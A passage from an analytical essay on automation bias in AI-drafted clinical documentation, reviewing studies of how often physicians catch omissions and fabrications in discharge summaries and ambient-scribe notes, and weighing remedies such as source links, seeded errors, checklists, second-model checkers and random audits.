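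In a survey afterward, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the drafts' general accuracy may have made the physicians less vigilant. That is possible, but the experiment didn't test it. Every physician saw the same 4 faulty drafts among 18, an error rate of 22%, which isn't low for a laboratory study. All the physicians also had AI drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies.

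The sample was also small. If 7 of 20 physicians catch an error, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 18% to 57%. But if the rate is about a third when errors are this common, it has limited room to drop as errors become rarer.

### Hospital courses at NYU Langone and Stanford

Hospital courses are much closer to the chart summaries at issue. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared two hospital courses for each of 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. The patient's physicians wrote one, and Epic's tool wrote the other with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents spent ten minutes reading each patient's chart, then three minutes improving each version, without knowing which was which. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'.

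Eight attending physicians then read the charts for ten minutes and compared the edited versions, again without knowing who had written them. They rated the model's versions as more complete. They rated the physicians' version as freer of fabrications in 52 of 200 comparisons and the model's in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the 52 differences were slight, and the attendings attributed many of the model's errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. Overall quality was about equal.

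Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. The result fits complacency and other explanations equally well. The residents didn't know which text came from the software, so trust in the software can't explain why they edited it less. They may have changed less because the model's text was already more complete. The study also can't provide a catch rate, because nobody counted the fabrications before editing. If the model's drafts started with twice as many and the residents removed the same share from both versions, the model's would still have ended up with more.

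In a ten-week Stanford pilot in 2025, a system based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted hospital course summaries overnight for the patients of 11 hospitalists. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), the hospitalists used its text in 57% of 384 discharges. They gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in 2. They judged that 88 of the 100 had no potential for harm, even unedited.

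Clinicians rated one AI-drafted discharge summary as likely to cause moderate harm, though independent reviewers decided that it posed no risk. According to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, the draft correctly described a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. But it left out that the patient had already completed the treatment course, and that the oral antibiotics were meant to prevent an unrelated problem. A reader without the chart would naturally have assumed that the oral drug continued the treatment.

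The overnight drafts sometimes omitted events that happened later, laboratory and pathology results that weren't in the notes, and details that the model failed to identify as important. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the researchers as saying that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review". But the researchers knew only about omissions that physicians had identified, so their count would exclude any that the signing physician overlooked.

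April Liang, a hospitalist and one of the researchers, found the drafts especially helpful for complex patients she met shortly before discharge. One draft mentioned a patient's anemia, which the family doctor needed to know about and which a doctor working without the draft might have left out. But a doctor who has just met a patient is also in a poor position to notice what a draft leaves out.

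The physicians thought the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed it saved three at most. Their reports of errors could be wrong by a similar margin.

### Notes drafted from a conversation

An ambient scribe is software that records a medical visit and drafts the note. The doctor who checks the note took part in the conversation, usually only hours earlier, so checking it should be easier than checking a summary of other people's chart notes.

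*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of their own drafts and reported omissions in 18%, fabrications in 11.5%, and misattributed or mistakenly included details in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. One draft wrongly told a patient to stay on the same dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

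In the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. If physicians were equally likely to leave a draft unedited whether or not it had a serious error, about 0.8% of notes, or 60 in the whole pilot, would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits. The true number is probably lower, since physicians presumably left good drafts alone more often than bad ones. The physicians rated their own drafts, but the researchers did not report which errors remained in the signed notes.

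Family doctors in Britain report equally varied habits in correcting AI-written notes. For *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 of them in August 2025, of whom 141 used ambient scribes. Among these users, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of notes. While 41% corrected nearly all their notes, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. The doctors who correct few notes may have simpler consultations, better software or lower standards, but the survey doesn't show which. Users most often reported errors when several people were in the room (38%) or the patient had a complex history (35%), so a doctor who learns to trust the scribe on simple visits could miss errors in harder ones.

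The most direct evidence that trust goes with lighter checking comes from a Romanian hospital. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed 56 staff who regularly used AI for clinical documents, mostly ChatGPT for discharge and referral letters. On average, they said they verified 70% of the AI's output line by line. Those who trusted AI more reported verifying less (a correlation of −0.31). This supports the argument's second premise, but the correlation is modest and relies on self-reported checking. The survey also doesn't show that better drafts caused the trust.

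### Wrong advice on a diagnosis

Qazi and colleagues studied a different task, diagnosis with AI advice. In their randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

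Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some wrong ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the three cases with errors accounted for the whole difference, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output, so this kind of training does not reliably protect people from wrong advice.

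Physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% in each group did, NEJM Clinician reports. The comparison group had correct AI advice rather than no advice. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect the benefit of correct advice, not harm from the wrong recommendations.

The trial is good evidence that physicians follow wrong output from a language model, but weak evidence of how often they would catch a wrong dose in a discharge summary. A diagnosis requires judgment, whereas a physician signing a chart summary can often look up the answer.

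### When users count the errors

At Stanford and UC Davis, and in the British survey, the people who reported the errors were the same people whose checking is in doubt. Their reports therefore can't be used to separate the error rate from the catch rate, which is the share of errors they noticed. The rate they report is the product of the two, so it falls if either one falls.

Suppose a hospital's clinicians report 120 errors in 1,000 drafts one year and 40 in 1,000 the next. The first year's figure comes from an error rate of 20% and a catch rate of 60%. The second year's could come from any of these:

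| Year 2 | Errors in 1,000 drafts | Catch rate | Reported | Escaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better model, same checking | 67 | 60% | 40 | 27 |
| Better model, weaker checking | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Same model, much weaker checking | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |

Clinicians missed 80 errors in the first year. Whether that number then falls by two thirds or doubles, the hospital sees the same drop in error reports and will probably conclude that the tool has become safer.

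Editing data have the same weakness. Taylor and colleagues propose that hospitals monitor how many notes clinicians edit heavily or not at all, to detect changes in vigilance. Hospitals could see that editing had changed, but not why. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, point out that a low edit rate could mean good drafts, superficial review or automation bias. Many edits also have nothing to do with errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* found that clinicians corrected names, doses and test details, but also turned paragraphs into lists, moved material between headings and cut repetition.

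The number of errors clinicians find depends heavily on how they look. The two clinicians agreed on at least one omission in 24 of 25 hospital courses when they used *OmitEHR*'s list, but in only 12 when an ordinary language model supplied the list. Stanford's physicians, who had no list, reported omissions in a quarter of their drafts. The gap suggests that user reports can greatly undercount omissions, though it doesn't measure what the Stanford physicians missed, because the drafts came from different systems and the standards for what mattered may have differed.

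A check of ambient notes gives a more reassuring comparison. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes from three commercial scribes. Its verification panel confirmed only 618 of 5,898 possible errors, so a looser standard would have produced a much higher count. Its companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, reports that 31% of the notes contained at least one confirmed failure. At UC Davis, the physicians had some concern about 32% of their own drafts. The products and definitions differed, so the similar rates may be a coincidence, but they give no reason to think that doctors who have just seen the patient overlook most faulty notes.

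To measure a catch rate, a hospital needs an audit by someone who did not sign the summary. The auditor compares the original draft with the chart, lists the errors that matter, and only then checks which of them are gone from the signed version. An auditor who sees the edits first will easily spot the errors that the clinician corrected, and the catch rate will look too high. The auditor will miss some errors too. That doesn't bias the catch rate if they miss corrected and uncorrected errors equally often, but errors that are hard for the signer to spot are probably hard for the auditor as well, which again inflates the catch rate.

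Wang and Wang recommend auditing both random cases and risky ones. A hospital needs the random audits to estimate its catch rate, because errors in risky cases may be unusually easy or hard to find.

### Which errors remain as models improve

The argument's fourth premise is that the remaining errors are no easier to see than the earlier ones. There is fairly good evidence that the mix of errors changes as models improve. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-4 made far fewer inaccuracies than GPT-3.5 but nearly as many omissions. At Stanford, with a newer model, omissions outnumbered fabrications by more than ten to one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites three audits of ambient scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Errors that put a checkable statement on the page seem to be declining faster than omissions, which leave nothing there to check.

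Obvious fabrications still occur, though. The same paper reports that two of the three commercial scribes wrote up physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. Any doctor who read the note attentively would notice the error.

Other errors are much more plausible. In the comparison of record summaries by Shemtob and colleagues, an AI summary wrongly attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening diabetes. The doctor had raised the dose because the patient was tolerating the drug, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. A rater caught the mistake by checking the full record. Someone who checked only the medication list would have seen the higher dose and missed the error.

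It is less clear that people find omissions harder to catch. *For the record*, a review of ambient documentation, suggests that they may, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. But the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* points out. That comparison rests on four errors, and the child's symptoms were in the message the physician was answering. So Biro's result probably doesn't apply to chart summaries, where the missing fact, like the lung nodule, may appear only in the chart.

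Language models are worse at detecting omissions than added or altered statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested them as reviewers. They gave a flawed note a lower score than its correct version 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement. When it was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

A model's errors could also shift toward the cases that clinicians get wrong themselves. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that a second reader reduces error only if it fails on different cases from the first. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. One would expect this if some inputs are harder for everybody.

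Their worked example is about diagnosis. In 1,000 cases, the clinician alone would be wrong in 95, the model in 75, and both in 15, about twice as many as if their errors were independent. A clinician who checks the model against their own judgment can then catch at most 60 of its 75 errors, or 80%. Suppose a better model avoids 35 of those errors, all in cases the clinician would have got right. The clinician can now catch at most 25 of the remaining 40, or 62.5%. The catch rate has fallen, but the clinician is just as careful as before and the same 15 errors get through.

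Amoei and colleagues warn that a model can complement its users less well even as its average accuracy improves. They did not measure this, and they know of no published count of how often a model and unaided clinicians fail on the same cases at a hospital that plans to use the model. The closest measured parallel is in mammography, where a newer version of the software left a higher proportion of cancers that radiologists had also missed.

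The same thing could easily happen with chart summaries. Both a model and a hurried doctor can easily miss a finding that appears once, near the end of a long scan report. For now, the shift from fabrications to omissions is well supported, but it is an inference that the remaining errors of each type are becoming harder to see.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have varied the error rate of clinical text and measured what share of the errors clinicians caught. Biro's experiment used one error rate. Qazi's trial used two, but one was zero, which left that group no errors to catch. NYU Langone has planned a randomized trial that gives only some clinicians the hospital-course tool, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The trial is meant to compare note quality and charting time, so it won't show how checking changes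 as the tool improves.

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, an older study of dictated notes, offers some indirect evidence. It counted errors of all kinds, many of them trivial, at three stages: in the software's draft, after a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and after the physician signed it.

| | Errors in the draft | After the transcriptionist | After the physician signed |
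| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 discharge summaries | 3,892 | 195 | 163 |
| 83 office notes | 2,513 | 128 | 53 |

The transcriptionists removed 95% of the errors in both kinds of document. The physicians, who received much cleaner text, removed 16% of the remaining errors from discharge summaries and 59% from office notes. This gap is consistent with the argument, but it could also arise because transcriptionists correct text for a living and had already fixed the easiest errors. The rarity of errors can't explain why physicians did so much worse on discharge summaries, which reached them with more errors per document (2.6) than office notes did (1.5).

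A proper test would hold the errors constant and change only how common they are. Hospitalists would review 200 discharge summary drafts each, with access to the patients' charts, and with other timed work to do, since the 1993 experiment found complacency only when people had competing tasks. The researchers would randomly assign each hospitalist to one of three groups:

- 20% of the drafts contain an error that matters.
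- 2% contain one.
- 2% contain one, and the researchers tell the hospitalists so at the start.

Four of the errors would be the same in every group and appear at the same points in the series, and only these four would count toward the result. They would include both omissions and wrong statements. The first would come after about 50 drafts, so that people had time to form a view of the software. If hospitalists in the third group caught more errors than those in the second, over-trust would be part of the problem. If they did no better, ignorance of the true rate would probably not be the main cause.

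In the laboratory, detection of rare targets fell by about 15 points when they became ten times rarer. To detect a fall from a catch rate of p₁ = 60% to p₂ = 45% with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 170

chances to catch an error. One person's four chances are not independent, because some people are more careful than others. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the number rises by 30% to about 221, or 56 hospitalists in each group. The trial would then need 168 hospitalists and 33,600 reviews. At five minutes per review, that comes to 2,800 hours of physicians' time, which may be why nobody has run it.

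Preparing the drafts for the trial would also be difficult. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* used language models to compare 98 clinician-written reference notes with transcripts of the conversations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a single fact completely from a note passed the paper's checks. The others failed mostly because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Clinicians outside the trial would therefore have to compare every draft with its chart beforehand, or the group meant to have a 2% error rate might actually have 10%.

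*CARE* (2026) shows how to score omissions. It had a list of the true omissions in each AI summary and recorded which source sentences clinicians highlighted as important but missing. The study had only three clinicians, and it varied whether they saw automatic flags, not how many errors the summaries contained. In the trial, auditors who didn't know each hospitalist's group would judge whether each of the four errors was gone from the signed text. They would also search a random sample of signed summaries for mistakes the hospitalists had introduced.

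Hospitalists who know they are in a study may check more carefully than usual, as the radiologists in Evans's laboratory perhaps did. A hospital could instead audit its signed summaries before and after it installs a better model. But at an error rate of 2%, auditors would have to review 8,500 summaries to find 170 errors, which would take about 1,700 hours at 12 minutes each. The errors left by the new model might also be harder to find.

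If the trial found the fall it was designed to detect, clinicians would miss 80 errors in every 1,000 drafts at the higher error rate and 11 at the lower one. The argument about weaker checking would be right, but patients would still be better off with the more accurate summaries unless each error missed in them did at least seven times as much harm as one missed in the less accurate summaries.

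## Ways to keep reviewers catching rare errors

Hospitals cannot wait for the missing trial to decide how clinicians should check summaries. They can make each check quicker, show reviewers more errors, narrow the search, or hand part of the work to software or auditors. Few of these remedies have strong evidence. A remedy also has to keep working as better models make errors rarer, and some would fail if errors became, say, ten times rarer.

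### Source links

A source link connects a statement in the summary to the chart entry that supports it. In the pneumonia example, a doctor could use one to look up the metoprolol dose in seconds. In Lijo's model, checking stops being worthwhile below a certain error rate, which is proportional to the average time it takes to find an error. If links cut that time from five minutes to 30 seconds, the threshold drops from 0.85% to 0.085%, so checking would still be worthwhile if errors became ten times rarer. But links only help if clinicians open them, and clinicians will find errors less often as the drafts improve.

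*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries with references to their source notes. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight heart failure patients, using the chart alone for some patients and the chart plus a summary for the others. They averaged 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without it, not a significant difference (p = 0.46). Accuracy was also about the same.

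The physicians had to record whether they had opened the chart, even just to verify the summary. For 69.5% of the questions, they used only the summary. These answers were as accurate as those from the chart, so the lack of checking did no measurable harm, but it shows how often people leave references unopened. The references were listed at the bottom of the summary, and clickable links might get more use. Every summary had references, so the study can't show whether they improved checking.

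Some of the physicians stopped using the summaries after noticing what they took to be minor inaccuracies. This is the opposite of complacency, and they lost any time the summaries could have saved them.

In a study, NYU Langone found more fabrications in hospital courses that began as AI drafts. It has since linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original note, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which gives no figures for how often clinicians open the links.

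The strongest objection to linking each statement in a summary to its source is that an omitted fact has no link. Suppose a scan report mentions pneumonia and a nodule, but the summary includes only the pneumonia. A doctor who opened the report to confirm the pneumonia would notice the nodule only by luck. Software that listed the chart entries the summary hadn't used wouldn't help either, because the summary did use the scan report.

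### Planted threats in airport screening

Seeding summaries with errors makes errors less rare for the reviewer. Airports have used this method for years, with software that projects stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives onto images of real passengers' bags. This is called threat image projection. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the projected image.

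Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bag images contained a projected threat. Screeners who caught more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, which were harder to find than the projected ones.

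Projected threats can look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one image in six, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to the other items in the tray. The effect on detection was small. They estimate that without these misaligned images, screeners would have missed 12.8% of projections instead of 11.7%.

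These studies show that planted threats can measure detection, but neither compared screeners who saw planted threats with screeners who didn't. Buser's screeners caught a growing share of them over the four years, but they may just have learned to recognize the images. The blood-cell labeling experiment provides better evidence that planted targets change behavior. When more of the images with known answers showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

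In principle, seeding should keep working as a summarizer improves. Suppose a hospital seeds errors into 3% of drafts, and the model's own error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. The share of drafts with an error then falls only from about 5% to 3.2%. If detection drops by 15 points for each tenfold fall in error frequency, as in the laboratory, the reviewer's catch rate falls by about 3 points, compared with 15 without seeding. Seeding also leaves the model as accurate as before, unlike deliberately varying the summarizer's reliability.

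People seem to adjust to each kind of target separately, so planting dose errors in summaries may do little to help reviewers notice missing scan results. Convincing errors are also hard to make. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in ten scientific papers to test AI reviewers, but the first set was too basic for the benchmark to be useful. They had to delete text as well as insert mistakes to make good ones.

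Clinicians would also see seeded errors far less often than airport screeners see projected threats. Buser and colleagues found that a score had to be based on roughly 100 projections to distinguish screeners even moderately well. A hospitalist who signs four drafts a shift, 3% of them seeded, would need more than 800 shifts to see 100 seeded errors. A full-time reviewer who checks 40 drafts a day would need about 83 days. For ward doctors, seeding could therefore measure a department's catch rate but not an individual's.

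### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues show why seeded errors solve the incentive problem that Bastani and Cachon described. Let p be the error rate, a the effort a reviewer puts into a draft, d(a) the chance that this effort catches an error, and k(a) what the effort costs the reviewer. The reviewed text is then correct with probability

x = 1 − p[1 − d(a)].

A little more effort raises x by p·d′(a). If an accuracy of x earns the reviewer w(x) on average, more effort is worthwhile only while

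p·d′(a)·w′(x) ≥ k′(a).

If the error rate p falls tenfold, w′(x), the reward for each extra point of accuracy, must rise tenfold to sustain the same effort. With a fixed payment per correct draft, total pay then rises tenfold too. Another rule could pay little for ordinary accuracy and much more close to perfection. But to work at every error rate, its slope must be at least C/(1 − x), where C is a constant that depends on the effort required. Integrating that slope gives a minimum payment of about C ln(1/p) for a risk-neutral reviewer, which grows slowly but without limit as p falls.

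The proof requires one fixed payment rule to work at every error rate, so it doesn't rule out changing the rule as errors become rarer. In the earlier example of a 12-minute check, the bonus for each correct draft had to be at least 1,333 minutes' pay at an error rate of 1%. A single bonus for a batch of 100 drafts without errors need only be about 2,230 minutes' pay, or an average of 20 minutes per draft, because checking raises the chance of a perfect batch from 37% to 90%. If errors became ten times rarer, a batch of 1,000 would work equally well. But the hospital would have to find out whether all 1,000 drafts were correct, and a careful reviewer would still lose the whole bonus one time in ten.

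Yin and colleagues instead pay a bonus b for each seeded error that the reviewer corrects. If a share s of drafts contain a seeded error, a reviewer who is indifferent to risk chooses the effort at which

s·b·d′(a) = k′(a).

The required bonus doesn't depend on the model's error rate, p, so the same bonus works however accurate the summarizer becomes. If the hospital seeds errors in 3% of drafts, it must pay a bonus of at least 444 minutes' pay for each seeded error caught. That minimum averages 12 minutes' pay per draft, which equals the time checking takes. The hospital also knows what the seeded errors are, so nobody can argue that a trivial edit was a correction.

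Seeding drafts with errors works only if reviewers can't tell seeded drafts from ordinary ones. If they can partly tell, they check ordinary-looking drafts less carefully, and if they can always tell, they have no reason to check those drafts at all. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that people have already corrected, since these look natural. For chart summaries, this collection would contain too few omissions because it includes only errors that somebody noticed. Errors found by auditors would be a better source.

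Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated workers who behaved much as the theory assumes. Hospitals might also be reluctant to pay doctors for each error they catch, but could still tell them which seeded errors they missed.

### False statements in a live record

The main objection to seeding errors is that it puts false medical information in front of someone treating a patient. Projecting a fake bomb onto a baggage X-ray doesn't put a bomb in the bag, but a wrong dose in a discharge summary can harm somebody. The hospital's software would have to store the correct text, reveal the seeded error when the doctor signs, and restore the correct text before anyone else could read the summary. Even then, the doctor might remember the wrong dose, a nurse might have seen the unsigned draft, or the software might fail.

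The risk of seeded errors leaking into care matters more as the summarizer improves. Suppose a hospital seeds 300 of 10,000 drafts with errors, and this raises the catch rate for real errors by 15 percentage points. If 100 drafts contain a real error, reviewers catch 15 more of them, so seeding does net good as long as fewer than 5% of the seeded errors leak into care. If only ten drafts contain a real error, reviewers catch 1.5 more on average, and the acceptable leak rate falls to 0.5%. Seeding may keep reviewers just as alert in both cases, but in the second there are fewer real errors to catch and just as many seeded ones.

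Clinicians could review drafts about past or synthetic patients in a test environment, where mistakes can't reach the live record. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* describes broad support for simulation in healthcare AI, including synthetic data and systems that run in the background without affecting care. Such tests could measure how often clinicians catch errors and show them what they miss. But people may be more careful in a test, and errors will still be rare when they return to the ward.

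Evans and colleagues slipped mammograms with fictitious names into a clinic's normal work. A hospital could similarly add summaries of fictitious patients to the work of a full-time reviewer who doesn't know the patients. This wouldn't work for a hospitalist, who knows which patients are going home and would notice a fictitious one at once.

### Checking a few dangerous items

Hospitals could also ask clinicians to check only the items most likely to cause serious harm, such as anticoagulants, allergies and pending test results. This keeps each check short. If comparing the anticoagulant in the draft with the chart takes half a minute, and a missed error wastes 100 hours, the check is worthwhile as long as more than about one draft in 12,000 contains such an error. If a full comparison takes 12 minutes and catches 90% of errors, each of which wastes ten hours if missed, it is worthwhile only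 above an error rate of about 2%. Targeted review would probably remain worthwhile at lower error rates than any of the other remedies.

A specific question also makes an omission easier to find. Verma's physicians relied on the summary alone for 83% of the questions about past heart procedures, but for only 28% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors (a common class of heart drug), where the summary might have nothing to report. This suggests that people find it easier to confirm what a summary contains than to trust that information missing from it is also missing from the record. In ordinary work, nobody asks doctors such specific questions. If a checklist included a question about whether any scan report advised a follow-up, the doctor discharging the woman with pneumonia would have a reason to look.

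Several lists of what reviewers should check already exist. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends verifying medications, doses, allergies, body side (left or right), negations and follow-up in AI-written notes, but describes these measures as proposals whose effect on harm is unknown. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, suggests checking medications and diagnoses first.

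*One note in three*, which audited three commercial scribes, gives some support for these choices. Allergy and medication problems were the largest group of confirmed failures. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could have led a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. But this group made up only 111 of the 618 findings, so a clinician who checked nothing else would have missed most of the rest, including 53 findings in which the note left out the doctor's working diagnosis.

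Targeted review, in which clinicians check a summary against a list, may lead them to stop looking at anything that isn't on the list. They may also tick the boxes without thinking, like the operators Bainbridge described, who could write numbers in a log without noticing what they were. A short list that changes from time to time might delay this, but nobody seems to have tested one for chart summaries.

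### Forming a view before reading the draft

Before opening the draft, a doctor could write down the three or four facts that the next doctor most needs to know. The draft can't influence this list, so the method should work equally well however rarely the model errs. The list could also reveal omissions, for example if the doctor has written "lung nodule, repeat scan" and the draft doesn't mention it.

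The best evidence comes from a laboratory experiment with mammograms, not text, in which participants missed fewer cancers overall when they searched the image before seeing the computer's marks.

The method takes little work for a hospitalist who has treated the patient all week, but a doctor who has just met the patient would have to read the chart first. Busy doctors may also skip the list once they stop learning anything new from it.

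### A second model

Unlike a human reviewer, a second model won't miss more errors out of boredom when errors become rare. If it checks every draft and finds 80% of a certain kind of error, it should still find 80% when that kind becomes ten times rarer, though most of its flags may then be false. The hospital could send flagged drafts back to the first model for correction, so that false flags don't wear clinicians out. Each false flag would then use some computing time and create a risk that the rewrite introduces a new error.

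Models are already good at checking the statements a summary contains. *One note in three* cites a study of hospital course summaries in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements.

LLM judges are much worse at noticing omissions than at checking what a note contains, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports a partial solution. Asking a model whether anything is missing gives it nothing specific to look for. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 37% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of notes without one. A more cautious version flagged 25% and 2.7%, respectively. Both did badly when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. A patient's chart is usually much longer than one conversation, so listing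 every important fact in it would be harder.

The main objection to using a second model as a checker is that it may share the first model's blind spots and miss the errors the first is most likely to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* gives some evidence against this. When tested on research papers with planted errors, different models caught surprisingly different sets of errors, so combining them helped, although it remained unclear whether some kinds of error escaped them all. Clinical records may be harder, since a nodule mentioned once in a long scan report might be difficult for any model to detect. It would be sensible for a hospital to choose a checker from a different developer and test it on errors its own auditors have found.

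A second model can also identify errors in the drafts that clinicians accept. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an AI checker reviewed 1,570 drafted replies to patients. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. But a few subtle errors were slightly more common in the drafts they used. The largest difference, for failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, was 1.1 percentage points. That is one or two drafts out of 132 and could easily be chance, but it is consistent with clinicians noticing obvious faults more easily than missing advice.

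### Training, warnings and official guidance

Training is the most common recommendation and has some of the weakest evidence. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recommends teaching radiologists about AI and about their own biases, but doesn't test whether this reduces errors. The physicians in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of AI training and still did worse when some of the advice was wrong. A warning that the software can make mistakes becomes less convincing with every correct draft. Letting people see the software fail worked better for Bahner's students, but only against the kind of failure they had seen. Training should therefore include drafts that leave out information.

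Official guidance relies heavily on clinicians' attention. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, in its *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) on ambient scribes, tells clinicians to review every output for accuracy and quality, ideally as soon as the consultation ends. They should look for bias, fabrications, excessive shortening and missing information, and they remain responsible for the record. The commission also warns that clinicians are prone to automation bias. Its companion *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) adds that they must "always critically evaluate AI outputs" and calls for continual monitoring because software updates may not be obvious. Neither document specifies how long a review should take or recommends that hospitals measure how many errors clinicians miss.

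A 2026 article in BMJ Future Health reports that US, European and World Health Organization guidance recommends that clinicians review AI output. The article calls it a "fragile assumption" that people already stretched by patient care can reliably catch a complex system's errors. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter similarly argued in JAMA that human watchfulness is unreliable and that better design should support it, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024).

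Telling doctors to review every draft carefully is reasonable while drafts often contain errors that matter. But the instruction doesn't give doctors any more time, and it is hardest to follow when they find nothing wrong in nearly every draft.

### Replacing sign-off with audits

If errors become rare enough, there is a good case for ending routine sign-off and having auditors check a random sample of summaries thoroughly. *Artificial intelligence in pathology* argues that an AI tool saves no effort if checking its output takes as long as doing the task without it, and that good tools make spot checks possible. A signature after a one-minute read also makes a summary seem safer than it may be.

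If a hospital produces 20,000 summaries a year, reading each for a minute takes 333 hours. Suppose reviewers catch a third of the errors, roughly the share physicians caught in Biro's experiment with messages to patients. At an error rate of 1%, they catch 67 errors a year, or one for every five hours of reading. At 0.1%, they catch about seven, or one for every 50 hours. If each missed error wastes ten hours, sign-off saves more time than it takes only while the error rate is above 0.5%. If each wastes 100 hours, the threshold is 0.05%.

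To end sign-off, the hospital would need good evidence that the error rate in its AI summaries was below the threshold. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen summaries is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−nr) when r is small. This equals 5% when nr is about 3. So if auditors find no errors in n summaries, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

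| Summaries audited, with no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Auditors' time at 12 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 60 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 600 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 6,000 hours |

Confirming each tenfold drop in the error rate takes ten times as much auditing. With one-minute reads, this hospital would need more than a year to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Hospitals that use the same software could share the work if their charts were similar. Auditors also miss errors. If they catch only 60%, 3,000 audits that find no errors support an upper limit on the error rate of 0.17%, not 0.1%.

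The definition of an error matters even more. *One note in three* reports how a model reviewed possible errors in the same 115 notes under two sets of instructions. When told to reject any finding it could defensibly reject, the model found errors in 28% of the notes. That figure rose to 97% when it only had to ask whether a reasonable reviewer would want a correction. A policy that ended sign-off below an error rate of 0.5% would mean little unless it also specified who counts the errors and by what standard.

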